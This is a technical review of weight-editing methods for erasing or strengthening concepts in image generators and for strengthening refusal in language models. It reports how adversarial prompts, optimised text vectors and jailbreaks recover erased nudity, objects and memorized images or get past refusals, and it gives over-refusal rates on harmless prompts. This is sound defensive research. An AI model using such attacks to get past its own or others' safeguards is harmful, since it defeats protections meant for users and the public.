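*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit might work. In avoidance, the edit changes where a prompt steers the model, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. The prompt still steers the model toward the concept, but the model draws something close to it instead.

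They tested seven edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. Three of the edits are new here. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on unrelated concepts.

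| Edit | Ordinary prompts | Optimised prompts | Optimised vectors | Completing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |
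| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. RECE also does well against optimised prompts, and would look about as robust as gradient ascent if tested only with text. But optimised vectors bring the concept back in 58% of its pictures.

In the completion test, the unedited model runs the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. When the unedited model ran 10 steps, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. This is weaker evidence that the concept survives, because the unfinished picture may already contain the concept's outline, and a model might be able to complete an outline without representing the concept. A similar test, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture, has the same problem. The classifier also sees the part that was never missing, and its accuracy stayed above 60% after every edit.

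Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra noise after each denoising step and keeping the best of several pictures. Although this method doesn't search for a special input, it recovered the concept in 31% of cases after erasure with ESD-x, more than optimised prompts did. It recovered the concept in less than 3% of cases after erasure with gradient ascent or STEREO.

The three most robust edits also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some of their robustness may therefore come from a general loss of ability, since it is harder to recover the erased concept from a model that draws everything worse.

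As Lu and colleagues made the edits stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one consistent replacement for each concept, while the ESD edits produced varied pictures. These results fit their distinction, but the distinction classifies edits by their behaviour and doesn't locate anything in the weights.

None of the seven edits works by zeroing. CAD-Erase ranks weights by J_erase, the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Image generators typically amplify this difference to steer a picture toward its prompt, so CAD-Erase targets the steering and might be expected to produce avoidance.

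### Prompt attacks on zeroed models

The attack results of Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with that guess. They used two fixed lists of adversarial prompts for nudity (MMA and Ring-A-Bell) and two white-box attacks (P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk), which have full access to the edited model and fit their prompts to it. The table gives the number of exposed body parts detected for the fixed lists and the share of attempts that succeeded for the white-box attacks.

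| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA, detections | Ring-A-Bell, detections | P4D, success | UnlearnDiffAtk, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,941 | 414 | – | – |
| CAD-Erase | 62 | 5 | 69% | 68% |
| ConceptPrune | 98 | 83 | 76% | 78% |
| ESD | 279 | 95 | 69% | 76% |
| RECE | 481 | 4 | 63% | 68% |
| UCE | 971 | 64 | 83% | 84% |

CAD-Erase almost eliminates nudity on the fixed prompt lists, but prompts fitted to the edited model still make it produce nudity about two-thirds of the time. Against those fitted prompts, CAD-Erase does about as well as RECE, a closed-form edit, and at most slightly better than ESD, which uses fine-tuning. ConceptPrune, the other zeroing method, does worse than ESD on both the fixed lists and the fitted prompts.

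The results for objects are similar. Before any attack, the classifier recognised churches, parachutes and tench (a fish) in at most 2% of the images after CAD-Erase. UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 48%, 56% and 22%. Averaged over the three objects, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against CAD-Erase, 50% against ESD, 31% against RECE and 67% against ConceptPrune. ConceptPrune's rate is high partly because it had removed fewer of the churches and parachutes before the attack.

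Nguyen and colleagues take the attack results as further support for their view that a concept is stored in a few components, which their scores identify. The results from the fixed lists fit this view better than those from the white-box attacks. The white-box attacks brought nudity back in most attempts by changing the prompt, so the remaining weights must at least be able to produce it. That is hard to explain if the zeroed 0.075% of weights had contained the model's knowledge of nudity.

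They also attacked two newer models with the fixed lists. CAD-Erase reduced detections by 97% to 99% on Stable Diffusion XL and by about 90% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper reports no white-box attacks on either model, so these figures may overstate robustness as much as the ones for Stable Diffusion 1.4 do.

### Attacks on TRuST

Mansi and colleagues used the same four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All figures below are success rates.

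| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 79.7% |
| TRuST with CIP | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.27% | 1.18% |
| TRuST with CSR | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.46% | 1.75% |
| SalUn | 26.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 32.0% |
| RECE | 67.5% | 13.4% | 38.0% | 65.5% |
| UCE | 86.7% | 33.1% | 66.7% | 43.0% |
| ESD | 87.3% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

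TRuST has the lowest rate in every column. SalUn also fine-tunes only selected weights, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 32% of the time, so restricting training to selected weights is not enough to make an edit robust. Any of the other differences between the two methods could explain TRuST's lower rates.

TRuST's 1.18% and CAD-Erase's 68% come from different models and test procedures, and neither paper attacks the other's method, so these figures can't establish that fine-tuning is far more robust than zeroing. Results for the edits tested in both papers can vary widely with the setup. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE 84% of the time in one paper and 43% in the other, and P4D succeeded against RECE 63% and 38% of the time, though the results for ESD nearly agree. The gap between TRuST and CAD-Erase is larger than any of these discrepancies, so TRuST may well be harder to attack,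 but a reliable estimate needs one team to test both. The MMA figures are in different units, since Nguyen and colleagues count body parts and Mansi and colleagues count pictures.

All four attacks work through prompts. The TRuST paper reports no test with freely optimised text vectors, which is where RECE's apparent robustness disappeared.

Mansi and colleagues also ran two tests that change the model itself. In the precision test, they switched from 32-bit numbers to two 16-bit formats. After the CIP edit, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.9% of the time with 32-bit numbers, and 3.9% or 4.4% with the 16-bit formats. After CSR, the rate was 5.3% with 32-bit numbers, and 4.9% or 5.2% with the 16-bit formats. The edits therefore don't depend on digits that 16-bit formats drop. The paper doesn't test 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which round much more coarsely. It also doesn't explain why the 32-bit rates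 here are three to four times those in its main comparison.

In the relearning test of TRuST, the edited model was fine-tuned on 349 pictures of nudity for 30 steps. The share of risky prompts that produced nudity rose from 0.27% to 0.38%. The attack was brief, since CIP needed about 100 steps to erase the concept. The paper doesn't report a longer run or the same 30 steps on a model edited by another method, so it is unclear whether TRuST resists relearning or 30 steps would restore little in any model. In the LACUNA experiments on language models, further training did bring back personal data.

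### Memorized images after pruning

The most thorough test of recovery after zeroing concerns single images. For some captions in its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the original image almost exactly. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that try to prevent this by zeroing weights. NeMo looks for neurons in the value layers of cross-attention that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption, checks the influence of each, and zeroes all their weights. Wanda scores individual weights in the feed-forward layers in nearly the same way as ConceptPrune and zeroes the top 1%. The team that applied Wanda to memorization included the researchers who developed ConceptPrune.

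The recovery test, DoRI, optimizes the text vectors toward the memorized image without changing the model's weights. An image counts as memorized if a network trained to detect copies finds that at least one of ten generated pictures is a close copy. The table also includes four fine-tuning methods: ESD; Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat the target as a related but harmless concept; SISS, which trains the whole U-Net to forget one image at a time; and the researchers' own adversarial fine-tuning, described below.

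| Edit | Copied from the original captions | Copied from optimised vectors | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 14.44 |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 15.16 |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% | 16.86 |
| ESD | 11% | 98% | 13.45 |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% | 16.03 |
| SISS | – | 39% | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0% | 2% | 13.61 |

Both zeroing methods, NeMo and Wanda, seem to work until someone changes the text vectors. After NeMo, a single optimisation step recovered 73% of the images. UnlearnDiffAtk, which can only use actual text, recovered none after either method. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with 32 memorized images, were similar. DoRI raised the share copied from 6% to 100% after NeMo and from 0% to 53% after Wanda.

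With enough steps, a test this flexible can force a model to produce any picture, whether or not it was in the training data. After 1,000 steps, the unedited model reproduced all 100 ordinary photographs that Kowalczuk and colleagues tried. They therefore stop at 50 steps, where the rate for images the model had not memorized was at most 2%, compared with 8% at 100 steps and 25% at 150. Memorized images are distinguished by how quickly the model reproduces them. The attacks on CAD-Erase and TRuST lack a control of this kind, such as a concept that the model never learned.

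Zeroing more weights eventually removes nearly all the images. When Wanda zeroed 5% of the weights instead of 1%, DoRI recovered 8% of the images, and at 10% it recovered only 1%. But FID rose to 25.5 and then to 37.3, and at 10% the pictures for reworded captions also became much worse. After NeMo was repeated on the newly found vectors, up to five times, new vectors still recovered 99% of the images.

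### Where the images are stored

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is not local for three further reasons. They started DoRI from 100 random points for one image, and all 100 runs recovered the image, but the final vectors remained far apart. The activations these vectors produced differed about as much as the activations for captions of different memorized images. When they used Wanda to select weights separately for each vector, the selections overlapped by less than 60% in most layers.

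This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because many different inputs can lead to an image that is stored in one place. In the layers that NeMo uses, the activations are the text vectors multiplied by a matrix, so different vectors will almost always give different activations. Wanda and NeMo both choose weights by their activations, so their choices would vary too. In the experiments, neither method found a set of weights whose removal reliably erases an image without too much damage to the model, but a better attribution score might.

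### Fine-tuning against the recovered inputs

The method that worked fine-tunes the whole model on the inputs that DoRI finds. It first runs the caption through a model pruned with NeMo to generate substitute pictures that resemble the memorized image without copying it. It then repeatedly searches for text vectors that recover the memorized image, and trains the model to produce the substitutes from those vectors. It also trains on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's other outputs. Without them, FID rose to 31 in five passes. Removing all 112 memorized images took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

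ESD and Concept Ablation fine-tune the model but failed as badly as NeMo, so the table doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than zeroing. The successful method also fine-tunes, but it differs from them in at least two ways: it trains against adversarial inputs and can change every weight.

Other results partly separate these two differences. SISS can also change the whole U-Net but doesn't use adversarial inputs, and DoRI recovered 39% of the images after it. That figure includes nine images for which the researchers couldn't construct the training data SISS needs. They also combined adversarial inputs with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and could still recover images after 50 passes. However, LoRA restricts the form of the change, and here it covered layers throughout the network. The researchers didn't try adversarial training on only the weights that NeMo or Wanda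 selects, so the study can't show whether training those weights would beat zeroing them, or whether training the whole network is necessary.

The remaining 2% also depends on the strength of the test. Both training and testing used 50-step searches. When Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the same model with 100 steps from random starting points, they recovered 29% of the images, compared with 8% for images the model had never memorized. Training with 100-step searches reduced recovery to 5%. Adversarial fine-tuning is much more robust than the alternatives, but mainly against attacks about as strong as those used in training.

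Adversarial fine-tuning slightly improved FID, from 14.44 to 13.61, but its pictures did worse when a model of human preferences ranked them against those from the original and three other edited versions. Its average rank was 3.19, where lower is better, compared with 2.61 for the original and 2.97 for NeMo. One more pass of ordinary training improved its rank to 2.74, and DoRI then recovered 3% of the images.

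These percentages don't carry over directly to concepts. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, which it should no longer do once the concept is erased. ESD and Concept Ablation were designed for whole concepts, so a 98% recovery rate on single images overstates how badly they erase concepts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, which also used optimised vectors, the recovery rate for concepts was 66% after ESD-x and 32% after ESD-u.

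### Zeroing weights with a fine-tuning loss

In an earlier study, *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) compared zeroing and fine-tuning under the same loss. They first examined why adversarial prompts can recover concepts erased by ESD. In each layer, they picked the five neurons whose activations ESD had lowered the most. Adversarial prompts changed these neurons' activations more than those of other neurons, and in the paper's examples the neurons became active again as the concept returned. The selection method partly explains this result, since neurons that become less active when a concept disappears are likely to become active again when it reappears. Still, the result suggests that ESD had suppressed part of the original mechanism for generating the concept without removing it.

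They reasoned that a zeroed weight contributes nothing whatever the prompt, so an attacker can't reactivate it. Zeroing whole neurons seemed risky because a neuron may serve several concepts, so they zeroed single weights and let training choose which. Each original weight stays fixed but is multiplied by

1 / (1 + e^(−ηm))

where η is usually 10 and m is a trainable number that starts at 1, which makes the factor almost exactly 1. Gradient descent changes m to lower the loss from ESD or Concept Ablation. At the end, the program zeroes every weight whose factor is 0.5 or less and restores the others to their full values.

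Yang and colleagues report that this improved robustness to adversarial prompts by nearly 40% for nudity and 30% for art styles, compared with existing methods. So zeroing can be more robust than fine-tuning when both use the same erasing loss. This fits the example at the start of this section, where zeroing both weights blocked every input, though the TRuST results might suggest the opposite.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of zeroing weights from the effect of choosing different ones. The mask could zero weights in any convolution or linear layer, while the standard versions of ESD train only part of the U-Net. Fine-tuning only the weights the mask selects would show whether the advantage comes from setting them to zero. Both attacks in the comparison, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, search for prompts. A method that resists them may still fail against optimised vectors, as NeMo and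 Wanda did after withstanding UnlearnDiffAtk.

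## Experiments that strengthen a concept

Strengthening a concept differs from erasing it because zeroing can strengthen a concept only by removing components that suppress it. Suppose one component adds 3 to a concept's strength and another subtracts 1, so the total is 2. Zeroing the second component raises the total to 3, but zeroing can't raise it further. Training can raise the first component's contribution above 3. It can also build up a concept that the model never learned.

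Erasing and strengthening a concept also need different evidence. Almost any serious damage to an image generator will stop it from drawing recognisable churches, but damage is unlikely to make its churches better. A rise in accuracy on churches is therefore fairly good evidence that an edit changed weights relevant to the concept. Accuracy on other classes still needs checking, since the model might now draw churches for unrelated prompts.

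### Zeroing the weights that suppress an object

CAD-Amplify, the counterpart of CAD-Erase, zeroes the weights with the most negative scores under J_amplify, the objective based on five real photographs of the object. Nguyen and colleagues chose the photographs from those in ImageNette that ResNet-50 labels correctly.

They tried this on the five classes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew least reliably.

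| Class | Target before | Target after | Other classes before | Other classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Tench | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

Average accuracy on the target rose by 19 points, while accuracy on the other classes fell by about 2. This is a large gain for an edit that only deletes weights. The paper doesn't test deleting random weights, but that would be unlikely to raise accuracy this much. A more serious gap is that it doesn't compare the edit with any other method, such as fine-tuning on the same five photographs. It also uses ResNet-50 both to select the photographs and to measure accuracy, so part of the gain may come from pictures that are more typical by that classifier's standards.

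The effect on nudity was weaker. Zeroing the 0.1% of weights with the most negative scores for "naked" raised detections from 798 to 991 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 761 to 786 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Nguyen and colleagues give no CLIP score or FID for these edits, so the edits' effect on ordinary pictures is unknown.

### The cassette player and the limits of zeroing

Accuracy on cassette players almost quadrupled on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but reached only 27.6%, while the other four classes all ended above 93%. Nguyen and colleagues report only two classes for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 96.4% on parachutes and from 15.6% to 18.6% on cassette players. If these figures come from 500 pictures each, as in the erasure experiments, the gain on cassette players amounts to 15 pictures and could be due to chance.

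This pattern would be expected if zeroing could strengthen a concept only up to a limit. The model may have learned what a chain saw looks like but draw it badly because other weights interfere, while having learned little about what a cassette player looks like. There are at least two other explanations. ResNet-50 has separate labels for "cassette" and "tape player", so it may mislabel some good pictures, which would keep the score down whatever the edit. The attribution scores may also have identified the wrong weights, since they rely on the slope of the training loss, which is small in a well-trained model.

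Fine-tuning on the same five photographs would help decide between these explanations. If training the same weights raised accuracy well above 28%, the problem would be zeroing. If only training the whole model raised it that far, the problem would be the choice of weights. If neither did, the cause could be the classifier or the small number of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues did not run either test.

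### Doubling the neurons tied to a fact

Scaling up positive components avoids the ceiling in the opening example because it increases what supports the concept. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried this in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored feed-forward neurons by averaging gradients as SIMU does, but used gradients of the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of a fact, which left about four neurons per fact.

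Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. In a control for location, the same edits to about four neurons per fact, chosen only for high activation, each lowered the probability by about 1%.

The nearly equal effects in opposite directions fit the straight-line estimate. But the percentages are relative, so a 31% rise takes a probability of 0.10 to only 0.13, which may not change the model's answer. The average therefore doesn't show whether doubling can make the model answer correctly when it would otherwise be wrong.

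The effect may also shrink in larger models. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge? (2024)* reports that suppressing neurons tied to singular or plural verbs had a clear effect in GPT-2 but a weaker one in the larger LLaMA-2, where each neuron matters less. Those tests did not double any neurons, but the effect of doubling would probably weaken in the same way.

### Adding a new subject by zeroing

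With enough weights to choose from, zeroing can do more than the opening example suggests. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, used it to add new subjects to Stable Diffusion 1.4, such as a particular cat, from a few photographs. They looked for weights in the key and value matrices of the attention layers whose shrinking would lower

(denoising loss on photographs of the subject) + λ·(denoising loss on other pictures of the same category)

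The second term is a preservation loss, which keeps the model from turning every cat into the new one.

Each weight has a multiplier that starts at 1. Gradient descent adjusts the multipliers for 1,000 steps, after which the program zeroes every weight whose multiplier has fallen below a threshold. In the first step, a multiplier falls in proportion to the weight times the gradient of the loss. Since the loss is low when the model draws the subject well, the zeroed weights are negative components for that subject. They make up about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers.

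Deleting weights can produce a cat the model has never seen because different selections of weights give different totals. For example, keeping or deleting each of three weights of 5, −3 and 2 can give a total of −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 5 or 7. With millions of weights, there are enough combinations to approximate many outputs that the original model would not produce. The poor result for cassette players may therefore reflect a limit of CAD-Amplify, which scores the weights once and does not adjust its selection, rather than a limit of zeroing in general.

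Liu and colleagues also compared zeroing with training on the same weights. They froze the rest of the model and trained the selected weights to lower the loss above, using either 32-bit numbers, 16-bit numbers or a format with only four levels. They report "close performance" for zeroing and training in all three formats. This appears to be the only published experiment that trains negative components to strengthen a concept and compares the result with zeroing them.

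The evidence is sample pictures without scores, so it makes a large advantage for training unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. The selection also favoured zeroing, because the search had already run for 1,000 steps to find weights that lower this loss when they shrink. That may have left little for further training to improve. The task was to add a new subject, so the result may not hold for a familiar object that the model draws badly.

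A broader comparison includes DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole model, and Custom Diffusion, which trains the key and value matrices that process the text, along with the vector for a new word that stands for the subject. The scores below are CLIP similarities between the generated pictures and either the prompt or the photographs. Higher is better.

| Method | One subject, prompt | One subject, photographs | Four subjects, prompt | Four subjects, photographs |
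|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.344 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.597 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.352 | 0.722 | 0.269 | 0.632 |
| Cones | 0.361 | 0.725 | 0.285 | 0.653 |

Zeroing did about as well as training for one subject and slightly better for four. For several subjects, Liu and colleagues combined each subject's list of weights and searched again within the result. The paper gives no margins of error, and a difference of 0.003 means little.

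Cones needs 1,000 training steps for one subject, more than DreamBooth (800) or Custom Diffusion (600), although the batch sizes differ. Its practical advantage is that it needs less storage. A list of the zeroed weights takes up about 1.4 MB, whereas Custom Diffusion stores 72 MB of new weights and DreamBooth stores 3.3 GB.

### Two ways to make a model refuse

Two papers from Lexsi Labs strengthen language models' refusal of harmful requests, one by zeroing weights and the other by training them. The papers share two authors and draw on the same collection of harmful requests with matching harmless ones, but their methods differ in many other ways.

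Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, zero whole rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one output of a layer. They measure how strongly a model prefers to begin its reply with words such as "Unfortunately" over words such as "Sure". An attribution method then estimates how much each row pushes toward compliance. A row's final score is

(its rank on harmful requests) − (its rank on harmless requests) − λ·(its rank for predicting ordinary text)

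The second term spares rows that help the model comply with harmless requests, and the third spares those it needs for fluent writing. The score thus partly replaces a preservation loss. For each model and kind of harm, they tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows to zero. They kept the combination that made the model refuse harmful requests most often, normally with a limit of 10% on refusals of harmless ones.

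Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, use attribution to select parts of the feed-forward layers, usually 15% of the outputs in each layer and less than 5% of all the weights. They train these weights in two copies of the model. One copy learns to refuse harmful requests and the other learns to comply with them. The final weights are

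w + α·(w⁺ − w⁻)

where w⁺ comes from the refusing copy, w⁻ from the complying copy, and α is between 1.5 and 3.6. The subtraction cancels changes that both copies share, such as any general adjustment to the training prompts. The attribution score ignores signs, so the selected weights can include both positive and negative components.

Both papers tested Llama 3.1 (8B). The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The random rows are a location control, with the same number of zeroed rows in each layer.

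| Kind of request | Attributed rows zeroed | Random rows zeroed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% | 42.2% | 75.0% |
| Sexual content | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 52.0% |
| Medical advice | 76.8% | 0.3% | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| Legal advice | 56.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 28.2% |

Zeroing produced more refusals in four of the five categories, but with much worse side effects. For hate and crime, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal advice, the best settings zeroed about 10% of the rows. This reduced GSM8K accuracy to about zero and lowered MMLU accuracy by about 45 points, so the high refusal rates in these two categories have little value.

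Training did less damage to general ability, which Kasliwal and colleagues measured in two other models. In Gemma 3 (4B), MMLU fell by at most 0.9 points and GSM8K by at most 1.8. In Llama 3.2 (3B), the edit for crime lowered MMLU by 6 points, but the other edits lowered it by no more than 2.2, and GSM8K never fell by more than 3.

Both edits also made the models refuse some harmless requests. Llama 3.1 with the trained edits refused 1.4% to 5.0% of a general set of harmless prompts. Models with the zeroing edits for hate and crime refused up to 8% of the matched harmless requests. Eswar and colleagues also used a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The trained edits may look more selective than they are, because they were not tested on OR-Bench-Hard and the original models refused only about 1% of the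 harmless prompts that Kasliwal and colleagues used.

The two papers also count refusals differently. Eswar and colleagues use one classifier, while Kasliwal and colleagues count a refusal if either that classifier or a language model detects one. The unedited Llama 3.1 has a refusal rate for hate of 48.8% in the first paper and 61.8% in the second. The edits also act on different layers, use different scores, and have different rules for choosing their strength. To compare the edits themselves, researchers would need to train the rows that Eswar and colleagues zero, or zero the weights that Kasliwal and colleagues train, and run the same tests on both results.

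The amounts of computation are equally hard to compare. Zeroing needs no training but does need a search over settings. Eswar and colleagues used about six GPU-days for 70 combinations of model, attribution method and kind of harm, or roughly two GPU-hours per combination. The trained edit requires training two copies of the model for each kind of harm, with eight passes over the data per copy.

### How much the location mattered for refusal

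In the location control, the choice of rows clearly mattered for zeroing. Zeroing attributed rows gave a refusal rate at least 45 percentage points higher than zeroing random rows in every category, and for hate, zeroing random rows lowered refusals below the original model's rate. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows chosen largely for high activation, refusals of hateful requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. Yet two attribution methods that both worked shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, so there can be more than one useful set of rows even when most sets fail.

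The evidence for the trained edit is mixed. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the weights with the lowest attribution scores. The table shows refusals of harmful requests, with refusals of harmless ones in brackets.

| Kind of request | Gemma 3 (4B), highest scores | Gemma 3, lowest scores | Llama 3.2 (3B), highest scores | Llama 3.2, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2% (1.2%) | 91.0% (12.8%) | 80.4% (1.8%) | 91.2% (23.8%) |
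| Hate | 86.4% (1.0%) | 89.2% (1.6%) | 79.2% (1.0%) | 59.0% (1.2%) |
| Medical advice | 47.2% (1.0%) | 82.8% (36.4%) | 34.4% (3.4%) | 21.0% (1.3%) |
| Legal advice | 24.4% (2.8%) | 82.0% (37.6%) | 27.8% (4.8%) | 7.6% (0.2%) |
| Sexual content | 93.8% (4.6%) | 84.6% (15.4%) | 52.0% (6.2%) | 12.8% (1.0%) |

Editing the lowest-scoring weights usually produced more refusals, both correct and mistaken, than editing the high-scoring weights in Gemma, and fewer of both in Llama. Kasliwal and colleagues say the lowest-scoring weights fail to produce refusal in Llama, but the rate for crime reached 91.2%. Much of the difference between the two sets of weights could come from the strength of the edits rather than their location. Varying α for both sets would show which produces more correct refusals for the same number of mistaken ones. In a few rows, the high-scoring weights did better on both measures.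 For sexual content in Gemma, for example, they produced more correct refusals and fewer mistaken ones.

The paper also compares its edit with weight steering, which calculates the same kind of difference between two trained copies but changes all the linear layers. After weight steering, models refused more than 10% of harmless prompts in about half of the 30 combinations of model and category, compared with only one after the restricted edit. For crime in Llama 3.2 (3B), both methods refused about 80% of harmful requests, but weight steering refused 37.4% of harmless prompts and the restricted edit 1.8%. This suggests that restricting the edit helps, but weight steering also used LoRA, a higher learning rate and half as many passes over the data, so the restriction may not account for the whole difference. All the results come from a single random seed.

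### Training the parts that help with mathematics

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve language models at mathematical word problems. It runs the same training with and without a mask, which makes it a cleaner test of location.

For each problem, they collect one correct and one incorrect solution from the model. To find where the incorrect solution goes wrong, they give the model longer and longer beginnings of it and let the model finish each one. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong. In one problem, the model writes that six girls were absent, "but". It goes on to the right answer if the next word is "the" and to a wrong one if it is "no". When the model's usual solution is incorrect, they apply the same procedure to a correct alternative and look for the token that changes the answer from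 wrong to right.

Next, they train a mask over attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The mask doubles the output of the selected parts and leaves the others unchanged. Training favours parts whose doubling makes the right token more likely than the wrong one, and penalises each part selected. Finally, they remove the doubling and fine-tune only the weights of those parts, for up to 50 steps, to widen the gap between the two tokens.

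The table shows accuracy on new versions of the problems. The LoRA model is a separate comparison, trained on a larger set of ordinary worked solutions.

| Model | Original | Selected parts | All parts | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

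Fine-tuning between 0.17% and 1.59% of the parts gave nearly the same gain as fine-tuning all of them, and the differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds. The mask therefore shows that a small set of parts is enough, but it did not make training more effective.

The mask also did not reduce side effects in these runs. Prakash and colleagues measured changes in scores on two parts of MMLU, on TriviaQA (a test of factual knowledge) and on TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods). The changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.0 points both with and without the mask.

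The mask made more difference when the pivotal token was simply the first word where the two solutions differ. With this simpler method, training all parts of Gemma 2 (9B) lowered its TriviaQA score by 4 points, while training only the selected parts lowered it by 0.4. But in Gemma 2 (2B), the mask cut the gain in mathematics from 9.1 points to 2.9. Finding the pivotal token more carefully improved accuracy in every model, with or without the mask, so the choice of training data had a more consistent effect than the choice of parts.

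The experiment doesn't test a random mask. The main results also omit the accuracy of a model whose selected parts are doubled without training, so they don't show how much training adds to scaling. That would be a natural comparison because the mask was designed for doubling.

### Training safety neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small set of neurons to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It selects feed-forward neurons with a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts by the neurons' activations. A neuron qualifies if its probe weight is positive and unusually large for its layer. The method then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one shared update for each group. The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful replies, but it contains no jailbreaks,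 which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

In text-only models, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Behrouzi and colleagues report that this is comparable to full fine-tuning. Their method trains about 0.4 million parameters, less than one five-thousandth as many as full fine-tuning does. It also outperformed LoRA. In ten models that had lost some of their safety through further fine-tuning, training the groups of neurons found in the original models reduced the success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%.

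Like the mathematics experiment, these results show that a small trained update can be enough to strengthen a concept. They don't show how much the choice of neurons contributed, because NeST also differs from LoRA and full fine-tuning in its shared updates. The probe measures whether a neuron's activity correlates with harmful prompts, not whether changing the neuron causes a refusal.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) compares training the identified safety neurons with training an equal share of random neurons from the same layers, in models that take both images and text in several languages. Training the safety neurons consistently improved safety more. This is better evidence that location matters than a comparison with full fine-tuning. The size of the advantage may still depend on the learning rate, since Lee and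 colleagues needed a rate six times as high for random parameters as for some attributed ones. Masking the safety neurons greatly weakened the models' safety but had little effect on their general abilities.
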